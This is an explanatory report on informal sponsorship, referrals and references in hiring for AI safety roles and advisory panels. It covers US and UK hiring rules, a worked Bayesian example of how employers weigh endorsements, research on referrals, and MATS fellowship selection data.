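# Informal sponsorship and influence in AI labs and policy advisory bodies

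## Mentors, sponsors, referees and formal selection

Informal sponsorship is the use of personal standing to help someone else get a post, either outside the formal selection procedure or alongside it. In AI safety, these posts are at companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at government bodies that test those systems, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and on panels that advise ministers and agencies. People usually reach these posts through a formal step such as an application, interview or vote, but some also have a sponsor who speaks for them.

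Until 1883, the US federal government hired largely by political affiliation or personal connections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). The Pendleton Act of that year introduced open competition based on qualifications, at first for a minority of posts. Much of today's public hiring law is also meant to limit this kind of favoritism, but it has never covered private companies.

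### One researcher and her supervisor

Hannah, a hypothetical junior researcher, wants to work on AI safety. For a year, a senior scientist supervises her project, reads her drafts and warns her against experiments that won't produce useful results. That scientist is her **mentor**, a person who teaches and advises a junior colleague. A mentor has no duty to find the junior colleague a job, and many good mentors never try.

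Hannah's supervisor writes to a hiring manager he knows at an AI company to say that she is about to finish and is worth considering. This is a **referral**, an introduction of a candidate to an employer by someone already in or near the organisation. A few days later the manager asks how good her work is and whether she could run a project alone. The supervisor's answer is a **reference**, an assessment that someone who has worked with the candidate gives on request. If the manager has already hired three people this supervisor called excellent, and remembers that two were excellent and one was only competent, the reference is **calibrated**, and the manager can learn more from it than from the same letter by a stranger.

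A year later a government department is putting together an expert panel, and the supervisor proposes Hannah for a seat. He is now clearly her **sponsor**, someone who uses their standing to get another person a post by recommending, nominating or appointing them. He was arguably her sponsor already when he wrote to the manager. A reference need not involve sponsorship. If the supervisor had replied that Hannah was careful but slow, and that he would not put her in charge of anything yet, he would have given an honest reference without sponsoring her.

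One person can fill all of these roles for the same junior colleague within two years, which is why accounts of hiring often don't distinguish between them. These accounts also tend to merge three separate claims about what happened. Suppose Hannah gets the company job. A co-authored paper may be enough to show that her supervisor and the manager knew each other. It is harder to establish whether that tie affected the decision, since she might have got the job from a cold application. The evidence would have to include some comparison, perhaps with similar candidates who had no introduction. It is harder still to establish whether the tie led the company to make a worse choice, because that requires some idea of who would otherwise have got the job and how that person would have done in it.

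### Which posts count as safety-critical

A safety-critical role is a post whose holder tests AI systems for serious risks, sets or applies safety limits, or oversees those who do. Examples include an engineer who tests whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon, an official who runs such tests for a government, an executive who decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, and a board member who can dismiss that executive. A researcher whose job is to make models faster does not hold a safety-critical role, though the work may matter a good deal to safety.

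Members of advisory panels generally do not run tests or make decisions, but they influence which risks officials take seriously. People join panels through the same sort of introductions that lead to jobs, so it makes sense to study panel appointments and hiring together, although advisers have less direct power than testers or board members.

### Private employers

AI companies are private employers, which have wide freedom in how they find people. UK law prescribes no set recruitment process, according to *How employers should recruit*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace relations. Employers must still follow a fair process and obey discrimination and data protection law. They have no specific duty to advertise vacancies externally, according to the law firm Acuity Law. The position in the United States is similar. No specific law requires private employers to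 post jobs in any particular way, according to the Texas Workforce Commission's guidance for employers, *Job Postings and Recruitment*, though this is one state's account and details may differ elsewhere.

A company may lawfully run a **closed hiring round**, in which it finds candidates through contacts without advertising the post. Hannah's supervisor didn't break any rule by writing to the manager, and neither did the manager by replying.

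Anti-discrimination law limits how far employers can rely on personal recommendations. U.S. Army guidance lists recruitment, job advertisements, hiring and promotion among the activities covered by the main federal statutes on race, sex, religion, disability and age. Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, relates a standard example from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces these laws. An employer with a mostly Hispanic workforce recruits by word of mouth and most of its new hires are Hispanic, so the practice may violate the law. Acuity Law gives British employers a similar warning about repeatedly hiring on the recommendations of existing staff. Both warnings concern the effects of homophily, the tendency of people to know and recommend others like themselves.

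These laws cover only particular characteristics, though, and a network can be narrow in other ways. If a safety team had a good balance of sexes, ages and ethnic backgrounds but every member had trained under the same two professors, an employment lawyer would probably find little to object to.

### Federal jobs in the United States

By contrast, government posts are presumed open to competition unless a rule exempts them. US federal civilian jobs fall into three services, which the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*, updated in October 2026, describes in detail.

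The competitive service is the largest. *Competitive Hiring*, from OPM, the government's central personnel office, describes a process open to all applicants, which may consist of a written test, a review of education and experience, or an evaluation of other attributes the job needs. Agencies must announce vacancies publicly, which they do on the USAJOBS website. They then check candidates' eligibility, assess their qualifications and rank them. Until recently, many agencies let applicants score themselves on a questionnaire. The Congressional Research Service reports that, under a May 2025 plan, agencies may no longer rank people that way without special permission and must include at least one technical or alternative assessment in each competitive hiring process.

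About one-third of executive-branch staff work in the excepted service, where competitive examination does not apply. Some posts are excepted because examining applicants is impracticable (attorneys are the usual example). Others, known as Schedule C posts, involve policy or a close and confidential relationship with an agency's leaders. Most political appointees below the top two tiers hold Schedule C posts. A government website gives the title, the holder's name and the type of appointment for policy and supporting positions, but none of the fields listed by the Congressional Research Service shows who recommended the holder.

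The third service, the Senior Executive Service, had about 6,650 members in April 2026. Most are career managers who were selected through a merit-based competition. Agency leaders choose the rest without a competition, subject to the personnel office's approval.

Direct hire, which matters for technical work, falls between full competition and none. If the personnel office finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, agencies may skip the usual rating and ranking rules, but they must still give public notice. Agencies have been able to fill information security posts from the middle grades upward this way since 2003. Hannah must apply for a competitive post with everyone else, however warmly her supervisor speaks of her, but in parts of the excepted service, an official who trusts the supervisor has much more room to act on that trust.

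### Civil servants in the United Kingdom

British law is stricter on its face. A 2010 Act requires departments to select civil servants on merit on the basis of fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, a regulator independent of ministers, defines each term in its *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018). Merit means appointing the best available person, judged against the published criteria. Fair means assessing candidates without bias, by an objective and consistent process. Open means advertising the job publicly and letting anyone apply. The Commission's *Recruitment* page, updated in March 2026, gives the same legal basis.

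Suppose Hannah applies for a post at the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, and her old supervisor is on the selection panel. He must declare that he knows her. The department then decides under its own conduct rules how to handle the conflict, and must record what it did. The rules do not automatically remove him from the panel, but they forbid the panel to treat her more or less favourably because of her affiliations or where her friends work. After the assessment, the chair writes up its stages, the evidence and the order of merit. If there is only one post, the department must offer it to whoever came first.

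Ministers can agree the job specification and the make-up of the panel, meet the shortlisted candidates with a Commission representative present, and pass on their views, but they cannot sit on the panel or add or remove candidates. The prime minister chooses permanent secretaries, the most senior officials, from the candidates the panel has found appointable.

The law also allows appointments without fair and open competition, known as exceptions, for reasons including urgent, short-term or highly specialist needs. The Civil Service Commission counted 60,544 people appointed in 2024 to 2025, of whom 56,194 (roughly 93%) came through fair and open competition and 4,498 (roughly 7%) by exception.

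### Advisory committees

Panels follow separate rules. In the United States, the main statute is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It covers about 1,000 committees, according to the *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Management Overview* from the General Services Administration, which oversees them. Congress passed the act partly out of concern about unseen influence. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) recounts that a Senate committee feared that without public scrutiny "subjective influence not in the public interest" could sway federal decision-makers.

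The Act requires openness, and it requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. It does not prescribe how members are selected. Members of Congress, officials, professional societies, past committee members and the general public may all nominate people, and the agency head normally chooses among them. Some agencies publish a request for nominations, though none has to.

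The government rewrote the detailed rules in December 2025. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), an agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion must write down its criteria for selecting members and include them in the public notice of the new committee. The wording on recruitment is softer. Agencies "should conduct broad outreach" once they have worked out which points of view they need. The older rules required a balance plan describing how the agency would identify candidates.

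Members also differ in what they must disclose. Those who serve as special government employees give their own judgement and must file a financial disclosure. This is one form of **declaration of interests**, a statement of the jobs, money and relationships that could bias a member's judgement. Members who represent an industry or a campaign group are not government employees, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest, on the view that everyone expects them to favour one side.

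Much advice falls outside the Act. Roundtables, one-to-one meetings and small expert groups are exempt if they seek individual views and do not meet regularly to make collective recommendations. Subcommittees that report only to a parent committee are generally exempt too. If an official calls Hannah's supervisor for his opinion, and he suggests that she attend a workshop, no balance requirement applies to either conversation.

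### Five routes and what each leaves behind

Under these rules, people usually get a post in one of a few ways. A **discretionary appointment** here means one that a senior person or a board can make without comparing applicants. An **open call** is a public invitation, with published criteria, to apply for a seat on a panel.

| Route | Who decides | Record it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised competition | A panel or hiring manager, comparing all who apply | The advertisement and criteria; in the UK civil service, also an order of merit and a note of declared conflicts |
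| Closed hiring round | A hiring manager, choosing among people whom contacts suggest | Private messages and interview notes, if those |
| Discretionary appointment | A senior official, executive or board | An announcement; sometimes the legal authority for the appointment |
| Nomination | An appointing official or board, after someone proposes a name | The list of members; seldom the nominators or the names that failed |
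| Open call | The body that sets up the panel | The call, the criteria and the final membership |

In practice, appointments mix formal and informal routes. A panel chair may publish an open call and then phone three people to urge them to apply. The record will correctly show an open call but omit the phone calls.

The last column matters because informal influence usually leaves no record of its own. The supervisor's message to the hiring manager is in two private inboxes. The British rules are unusually demanding, but they cover only the people on the panel and what happens once a competition starts. Nobody has to record a friendly conversation six months earlier about what sort of person the department should look for. Departments must keep recruitment records for at least two years, and after that there may be none left for an outsider to request.

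The absence of any record of sponsorship does not prove that nobody spoke up for the successful candidate. It is not suspicious in itself either, since an appointment with no sponsor would leave the same gap. The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. Emails and board minutes tend to surface after a lawsuit, a sacking or a quarrel, so sponsorships that caused no conflict are less likely to appear.

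### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Published disclosures and official data rank first because a named body must answer for errors in a company's securities filing, a register of interests or a government count. These sources are good evidence that an appointment or a tie existed, but they do little to explain it. They can also mislead. The Commission recorded 234 breaches of its recruitment rules in 2024 to 2025, up from 71 the year before, while total appointments fell by 38%. It is unclear from these totals alone whether departments behaved worse or somebody checked more carefully.

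Sworn testimony ranks next, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and opposing lawyers or legislators can challenge weak points in their accounts. It is often the only way to learn what was said in a private conversation. But witnesses remember selectively, and those with the most to tell have usually fallen out with someone involved.

Selection datasets record who applied, who had a referral and who got in. They are less reliable on any single fact, because the organisation that ran the selection often compiled them. They are still useful because, unlike testimony, they allow researchers to compare the outcomes of candidates with a sponsor and similar candidates without one. A dataset that contains only successful candidates is of little use for this.

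Interviews with employers show what hiring managers believe they do, and few managers will volunteer that they hired a friend. A manager who says references count for a great deal is probably right about the general practice but may still be wrong about the last person hired.

Anonymous press reports are the weakest evidence. The reporter may know the source well, but readers cannot judge the source's motive or closeness to the decision. Two outlets with independent sources are stronger evidence than five that repeat the first story, and a later document or on-the-record confirmation can strengthen a claim further. Until then, such a report is reasonable grounds for thinking that people inside an organisation suspected favouritism, but not for concluding that it took place.

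## Why employers trust endorsements, and whom that leaves out

A hiring manager with a few hundred applications can learn only so much from CVs. Someone who has supervised an applicant for a year knows whether she finishes what she starts and whether her results replicate, so it makes sense for the manager to give that person's opinion a lot of weight. But relying on such opinions can shut out half the good applicants, even if every referee is honest and the manager isn't prejudiced.

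### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 75 places, and 100 of them are strong, meaning they would do the job well. The employer can't tell from the forms which applicants are strong.

Half the applicants, 500 people, know a referee whom the employer trusts. They are no better or worse than the other half, so 50 of them are strong and 450 are not. The referee endorses 60% of the strong applicants he knows (30 people) and 10% of the others (45 people). That makes 75 endorsements, 30 of them for strong applicants, so an endorsed applicant has a 40% chance of being strong, compared with 10% for an applicant picked at random.

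Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(strong | endorsed) = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 0.4

For an applicant who knows the referee, 0.06 is the chance of being strong and winning his endorsement, and 0.15 is the chance of winning it whether strong or not. The referee is useful because he is six times as likely to endorse a strong applicant as one of the others. His endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that an applicant is strong by six, from 1 to 9 up to 6 to 9.

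| Group | People | Strong | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the referee, endorsed | 75 | 30 | 40% |
| Knows the referee, not endorsed | 425 | 20 | 5% |
| Does not know the referee | 500 | 50 | 10% |

An employer who fills all 75 places from the endorsed group gets 30 strong people, about four times the 7 or 8 expected from drawing lots. The employer still misses 70 of the 100 strong applicants. Of these, 50 are in the half without a referee, and the referee mistakenly passed over the other 20. Better judgment could help him identify those 20, but not the 50 he has never met.

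Applicants without a referee are also at a disadvantage because the employer often can't tell whether they had nobody to ask or asked and were refused. If it lumps the two groups together, it sees 925 people without an endorsement, of whom 70, or 7.6%, are strong. Someone who never knew the referee has a 10% chance of being strong, but the employer would put it at 7.6% because the group includes people the referee turned down.

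Experience won't correct the employer either. A few years later, it can see that 30 of its 75 hires did well, a far higher rate than when it relied on application forms. It correctly concludes that this referee is worth listening to, but it learns nothing about the 500 people he didn't know, because it hired none of them. Even a well-calibrated reference has this weakness, since an employer can check a referee's past judgements only on the people it hired.

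A second source of information would help. Say the employer also gives all 1,000 applicants a work test that is exactly as accurate as the referee, so that 60% of the strong and 10% of the others pass, and that the test's errors are independent of his. Applicants who pass and have his endorsement now have an 80% chance of being strong, but there are only about 23 of them. The next-best group is people who passed and never knew the referee, at 40%. (People who knew him, didn't win his endorsement and passed anyway are at 23%.) If the employer knows who had a referee to ask, it can fill the remaining places with people who passed and didn't have one. It then gets about 39 strong hires instead of 30, and most of its intake comes from the half it used to ignore. The drawback is the extra work, since somebody has to write, run and mark 1,000 tests, while the referee's opinion takes almost no effort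 to get.

### When referees overrate their friends

Now suppose that 100 of the 500 people the referee knows are his friends and that, as in every other group, one in ten of them is strong. He judges the other 400 as before, but he endorses 90% of his strong friends and 40% of his other friends. He therefore endorses 9 strong friends and 36 who aren't strong, so an endorsed friend has only a 20% chance of being strong.

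His list now has 105 names, and 33 of them are strong applicants. His friends make up a tenth of all applicants but 43% of the list. An employer that fills its 75 places from the list, without knowing who the friends are, can expect about 24 strong hires, down from 30. The loss falls mainly on strong applicants who know the referee but aren't close to him. He endorsed 24 of them, all of whom would have been hired before, and now only about 17 are.

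But 24 strong hires is three times what chance would produce, so an employer that compares its hires with a random draw will keep thinking it has an excellent referee. It would do somewhat better if it asked the referee how he knows each person. It could then hire all 60 endorsed non-friends, fill the last 15 places with friends, and expect 27 strong hires.

In this example, the endorser's recommendation of a friend still has some value because he turns down most of the friends who don't deserve one. If he endorsed every friend regardless of merit, the employer's estimate would stay at the initial 10%.

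### What referrals bring employers

*What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that people find 25% to 40% of European jobs and about half of American ones through their networks. It also summarises earlier comparisons of referred and other staff, including Burks and colleagues (2015) and Brown and colleagues (2016), in which referred workers tended to stay longer and cost less to recruit, and in some cases were more productive.

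One weakness of comparisons like these is that referred people may differ from others in ways unrelated to the referral. Experiments avoid some of this problem. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) describes online field experiments by Pallais and Sands (2016) in which referred workers performed better and left less often. It also describes an experiment in South Africa by Abel and colleagues (2020), in which applicants with a letter of reference were more likely to hear back from employers, and the letters helped employers pick more able people.

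Friebel and colleagues ran a trial in a large grocery chain in eastern Europe. They randomly assigned all 238 stores, with more than 10,000 workers, to one of five conditions for 13 months. One group had no referral programme, and another encouraged staff to refer people but didn't pay them for it. The other three encouraged referrals and paid a bonus, set at a different level in each group, if both the employee and the new recruit stayed at least five months. The largest bonus was 40% of a month's take-home pay.

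Stores that offered encouragement alone got no referrals. Even with the largest bonus, referrals made up only 5% of hires. Referred employees were 19% less likely to be absent than similar colleagues, though that difference could be due to chance. They were also 40% less likely to leave, but this advantage shrank as the bonus rose. The researchers suggest that an employee who cares about a friend will normally recommend her only for a job that suits her, and that money makes the employee less selective. In the worked example, the bonus would raise the 10% rate at which the referee endorses people who aren't strong.

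The programme cut staff turnover by roughly 15%, but most of that didn't come from better recruits. Turnover fell even in treated stores where nobody made a referral, and about 95% of the savings came from non-referred workers staying longer. Surveys suggested that staff liked having a say in hiring. The trial is therefore good evidence that a referral scheme can pay for itself, but weaker evidence that referees know something valuable. The researchers randomised stores, so the comparison between referred and non-referred people within them was not randomised. Managers also did little screening, since the chain hired 97% of the people its staff referred.

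### Close friends and distant acquaintances

A contact can help someone get a job by vouching for them or by telling them that the job exists. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that distant acquaintances, or weak ties, are especially useful for hearing about jobs, because they move in other circles and hear news that your close friends mostly don't. Wang and Uzzi (2022) wrote in a commentary in *Science* that nobody had put the foundations of this theory to a causal test until a recent set of experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn users.

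LinkedIn suggests people a user may know. In 2015 and 2019 the company randomly gave users different versions of this feature, some of which led them to add more weak ties and some more strong ones. The 2019 round alone covered over 16 million people and produced about 2 billion new connections. The researchers, two of whom work or worked at LinkedIn, then looked for users who joined a company where one of their connections had started at least a year earlier. They counted only pairs who had been connected for at least a year before the second person joined.

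In the raw data, strong ties looked more useful, as they had in earlier studies. But close friends often share a profession and a city, so they might end up at the same company without either helping the other. When the researchers used only the differences that the random assignment had created, the chance of following a contact into a company rose with the number of shared connections up to about ten, then fell. Ties of middling strength therefore worked best by that measure. When the researchers measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties worked best.

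New weak ties led people to apply for more jobs in the more digital industries, including those best suited to machine learning, while strong ties had a larger effect in industries that used less software. This part of the study counted only applications in the three months after the experiment, because the 2019 round was too recent to measure the jobs that followed.

The data don't show whether anyone vouched for the people hired. Someone who joined a contact's company may have seen the contact's post about a vacancy, asked her about the company, or simply noticed that it existed. The experiments are strong evidence that acquaintances help people move between jobs, but they don't measure how much employers rely on an acquaintance's word.

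### Whom people think to recommend

In the worked example, chance decided who knew the referee. In life, homophily decides a good deal of it.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants went to well-known universities and 500 didn't, and that each group contains 50 strong people. The referee went to a well-known university and knows 400 of the first group and 100 of the second. He favors neither group and endorses 15% of the people he knows in each. His list contains 60 people from well-known universities and 15 from elsewhere. If some of these 75 later become referees and mostly know people from places like their own, the next list may be at least as lopsided.

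That homophily affects whom a referee knows, but he may also pass over people he does know. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, tested for this with a firm's recruitment drive in Malawi. The sample was 767 job applicants in Blantyre and Lilongwe in 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*. The researchers varied the instructions and rewards they gave applicants. When men could choose whom to refer, they referred few women. When explicitly asked for a female candidate, they were able to refer qualified women.

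The men evidently knew suitable women and didn't put them forward. Paying the men according to how well the person they referred performed didn't change this, which is evidence against the idea that referees with something at stake will search more widely. A more specific request did work, at least in this case. The experiment covered one firm's recruitment in two cities, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size elsewhere.

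### Letters for doctoral places

The closest parallel to research hiring is admission to economics PhDs. Bai and colleagues studied 6,320 applications to one programme between 2013 and 2019, with more than 20,000 letters from about 10,800 referees. They traced which applicants went on to a top-ten economics department, and about one in five did. They built one score from the GRE, a standardised graduate entrance exam, and another from referees' ratings and the text of their letters.

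The score from referees' letters had about 42% more weight in the model than the exam score. An applicant one standard deviation above average on the exam and average on the letters had a 25% predicted chance of reaching a top-ten department. With the scores reversed, the chance was 32%.

This may seem odd, because referees have good reason to exaggerate. Nobody rewards them for accuracy or punishes them for praising a mediocre student, and over half their ratings placed the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group. But some referees give lower ratings, and committees seem to read the letters with some scepticism. Other things equal, applicants whose letters had a higher share of positive words were slightly less likely to get in.

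How much a letter tells a committee also depends on who wrote it. About a third of the referees wrote two or more of the letters in the data, and together they produced 63% of the total. When the same applicant had letters from both a frequent writer and a one-time referee, the frequent writer gave lower ratings on average. Frequent writers' ratings also varied more between strong and weak applicants, and tracked the exam scores a little more closely. A committee that has read ten letters by the same professor can also compare a new one with the others.

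Committees appear to have given these referees a great deal of influence. Among applicants with three letters and the same scores, those with letters from three frequent writers had about four and a half times the odds of a top-ten place as those with letters from none. Part of this gap could arise because weaker students avoid professors who will compare them with better ones, and because the scores don't capture everything a committee notices. The study is observational, so it can't separate a referee's influence from her ability to spot talent, or from the talent of the students who approach her.

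Frequent letter writers are also much better known. About 54% of referees who wrote five or more letters were in the top tenth of a widely used ranking of economists, compared with 12% of those who wrote only one. The number of such people is limited, and so is the number of students each can supervise. Among applicants from the Ivy League and four similarly selective universities, 48% had letters from three frequent writers and 4% had none from frequent writers. For women from outside the United States, the figures were 36% and 14%. In that group, 22% of those with letters from three frequent writers reached a top-ten department, compared with 1% of those with none.

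To see whether the committees' trust was justified, Bai and colleagues followed 2,456 of the applicants into the job market. Five or six years later, those with better letters were more likely to be assistant professors at a top-ten department, even compared with others from equally ranked PhD programmes. The exam score no longer predicted this once the programme was taken into account. The researchers found no sign that students helped by frequent letter writers did badly later, which would have suggested that committees were simply favouring the well connected.

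That is only partly reassuring. Only 52 people in the sample got a job at a top department, so the estimates rest on few cases. Economics departments also read letters from well-known economists when they hire, so getting one of these jobs partly reflects the judgment of the same network. A researcher who did excellent work at a less famous university would count as a failure by this measure.

### Contest and sponsorship

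In 1960 the sociologist Ralph Turner contrasted two ways a society can let people rise, contest mobility and sponsored mobility. The Encyclopedia.com entry *contest and sponsored mobility* describes a contest as open competition under common rules, in which people can choose among many strategies and are selected as late as possible. Under sponsorship, an elite or its representatives choose recruits early, put them on a fast track and exclude the rest. Turner thought American schooling was closer to a contest and English schooling closer to sponsorship.

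Turner was describing ideal types, simplified models that no real country fits exactly. Noel (1962) objected that Turner had still exaggerated the English case. If pupils there could not win elite status by "any amount of effort or strategy", as Turner had put it, motivation could play no part in their careers. Yet people often used motivation to explain why two English children with the same IQ fared differently.

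Both patterns can exist in one selection system. Economics admissions look like a contest, because most programmes let any graduate apply for a fee and require the same documents from everyone. But those documents include a recommendation letter, and the letters that carry most weight come from a small number of professors who chose their students earlier, often by taking them on as assistants or inviting them to seminars. An ambitious student can pursue such a professor, so Noel's point applies here too, but only if one teaches at her university or she has some other way to reach one.

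Being chosen early also affects a person's abilities. A student who spends two years working with a leading researcher learns things that a rejected classmate doesn't, and by the time both apply for jobs, she may really be the better candidate. An employer who then compares them fairly will still repeat the researcher's earlier decision.

### How much of this applies to a small field

AI safety is far smaller and more specialised than any of these labour markets. The reasoning in the worked example still applies, because it requires only that referees judge better than chance and that some applicants can't reach one, but the 40% figure does not. If strong applicants were one in a hundred instead of one in ten, the same referee's endorsement would raise an applicant's chance of being strong to almost six times the base rate, rather than four times, but that chance would still be only about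 6%. Employers looking for rare skills therefore have good reason to consider endorsements but little reason to rely on them alone.

A small field also makes it harder to get an independent second opinion. In the worked example, a second endorsement raises the chance that the candidate is strong from 40% to 80% if the second referee judged independently. If that referee was only repeating the first one's view, the chance stays at 40%. Where the senior people all know one another, an employer may collect three warm references that all rest on one person's judgment.

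The admissions study is the best guide here because it concerns research talent, expert referees and a shortage of well-known ones. It also argues that committees without an exam score would rely more on letters and on the name of an applicant's university. AI safety has no common entrance exam, so letters may carry more weight there than in economics. Selection data from MATS, a fellowship programme for newcomers to AI safety, are a more direct test.

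The Malawi result probably carries over in direction, though the size of the effect could be quite different because women's position in the two labour markets differs so much. Most of the grocery results don't carry over, because a cashier's job has so few requirements that almost anyone's friend could do it, and the chain was constantly replacing people who left. The finding about bonuses is a partial exception, since a payment could tempt a software engineer to recommend a marginally qualified friend just as it tempts a cashier.

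The LinkedIn results need the most caution because they come from a huge and varied network, where an acquaintance often knows about companies that a user has never heard of. In a field with a handful of well-known employers, most serious applicants already know where to look, and many of their contacts know each other. An acquaintance matters more in a closed hiring round, where someone with the right skills but no link to the employer may never learn that the job existed.

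## Fellowships and the mentor's reference

Many newcomers to AI safety first work with a senior researcher on a fellowship, a funded period of supervised research that usually lasts a few months. A prominent example is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit programme in Berkeley and London. It has published a lot of its selection data online, so outsiders can use the data to check some common beliefs about references.

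For summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the research institute RAND and several safety nonprofits. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Most run their own project, which they settle on with their mentor in the early weeks. MATS has them write a research plan and present a poster to people from the field.

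Suppose Hannah spends the summer in MATS with a mentor from a company's safety team. By September he has read her drafts and seen how she dealt with a failed experiment. She now has a referee whom employers know and who can say something specific about her, though MATS doesn't oblige him to recommend her.

Most mentors seem willing to recommend their fellows. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors rated fellows 8.1 out of 10 on average, where 10 meant a very strong belief that the fellow should get support to continue their research. With an average that high, the rating probably helps fellows find opportunities more than it helps employers identify the best fellows.

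References also matter for getting into a fellowship. MATS accepts about 4% to 7% of applicants and lists credible references among the strengths of its best applicants. It suggests joining other research programmes first and publishing work, partly to gain good referees. An applicant may therefore need a reference from one mentor to get a place with another, whose reference then leads to a job.

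### How MATS chooses mentors

For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS had 87 would-be mentors, who wanted about 223 fellows in total. It had room for 80. Its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they asked outside advisers to judge the mentors. They listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. These 12 came from safety nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grant-making organisations.

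Advisers mostly rated applicants in fields they knew. All but one application had at least three reviewers, and the median was four. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 out of 10 or higher, after allowing for conflicts of interest and for how confident the advisers were. It also took some people rated between 5 and 7, to widen the range of research and offset any bias in its choice of advisers. MATS then used ratings from advisers, staff and former fellows to help decide how many fellows each mentor could have.

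MATS calls this arrangement a chain of trust. Staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. It's a sensible way for a small staff to borrow expertise, but a bias at the top affects every later choice. If the advisers undervalue a line of research, it will have fewer mentors, and so fewer fellows who can later supply references in it. The rule for people rated between 5 and 7 reduces this problem, though the staff who apply it also picked the advisers.

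MATS at first published only statistics about its advisers, and some readers objected that they couldn't judge the process without names. MATS replied that anonymity made ratings more honest, as in academic peer review. It later named some of the advisers but didn't disclose what each had said about whom. That is a reasonable compromise for the people being rated, but outsiders still can't check whether an adviser recommended a friend.

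The people who fund, run and supervise these programmes also overlap. According to its staff and board page, MATS has the AI programme director of Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, on its board. The page also lists the chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that supplies mentors. Neither tie is evidence that the person influenced the choice of any mentor or fellow.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

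Until recently, each mentor's group, which MATS calls a stream, reviewed its own applicants. For its tenth cohort (10.0), in summer 2026, MATS switched to a central review before mentors saw any applicants. In the first stage, a large language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second, a language model scored the remaining applicants' materials against set criteria. In the third, mentors reviewed the applicants to their own streams and ranked the ones they wanted.

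For the empirical track, which was by far the largest, the score was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants each earn 4 points for research skills, the one with direct experience adds 2.0 points to their total and the one from a distant field adds only 1.2. Referees are not part of the formula, but it favours people who have already done this sort of research, and they are more likely to know someone in the field.

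Descriptions of the process put the number who reached the mentors at about 600. The actual count was higher, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 23.6% |
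| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people mentors ranked went on a waiting list. The central review removed nearly 1,400 people, but mentors still turned down about three-quarters of those they saw, so their judgement decided who got in.

Some applicants also reached the mentors by routes that bypassed the score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers three of these routes. MATS advanced 14 people for top results on a coding test, and mentors ranked 5 of them. It advanced others because the language model had recommended them for a particular stream. Excluding people recommended only to Neel Nanda, this group had 118 people, and mentors ranked 13 of them. Nanda works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and runs his own selection process alongside the main one.

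The treatment of Nanda's trainees is the closest thing to sponsorship in the data. Of the 23 people he had trained who also went through the main process, 14 failed the scoring stage. Mentors still ranked 8 of those 14, the same 57% as among his trainees overall. They ranked none of the 892 other empirical-track applicants who failed that stage without a special exemption, though most of those applicants never reached a mentor. Still, having trained with an established mentor could rescue an application that the score had rejected.

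It's hard to say whether that was a good thing. Nanda had presumably seen these people do research, whereas the language model had only graded what they wrote about themselves, so his judgment may well have been better. He may also have been generous to people he knew. Their average score was 2.12, lower than the 2.46 for all the empirical applicants who reached mentors but higher than the 1.78 for the other rejected ones. The program had only just begun when MATS did this analysis, so there was no evidence yet of how they performed.

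Central review doesn't seem to have changed the balance between men and women much. In cohort 10.0, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' bar, according to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* Women did better than men in two of the three previous cohorts and worse in the other, and the margins of error overlap in every cohort.

### Who analysed the selection

These figures come from 31 unsigned analyses. MATS (2026) wrote the overview, dated 10 May 2026, to help design the autumn round. Whoever did the work had access to applicants' files and mentors' private evaluations, so it was almost certainly an insider. One note describes labelling referees as a step on "Sanyu's" side, and Sanyu Rajakumar is the programme manager who runs the application process, according to his MATS profile. He, or someone working closely with him, is the most likely source.

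An insider knows what the data mean but is also assessing a process that he or his colleagues designed. The analysis isn't especially flattering to MATS, which makes it more credible. Its written summaries are less reliable than its tables and don't match them in several places, so the figures below come from the tables.

### Referees from AI safety organisations

Each applicant in cohort 10.0 could name up to two referees, and an AI tool sorted the referees by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* counts an applicant as successful if at least one stream ranked them. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines how people did once they were in the programme, measured by mentors' average scores out of about 10. It uses cohort 9.0, the only one with data on both referees and performance.

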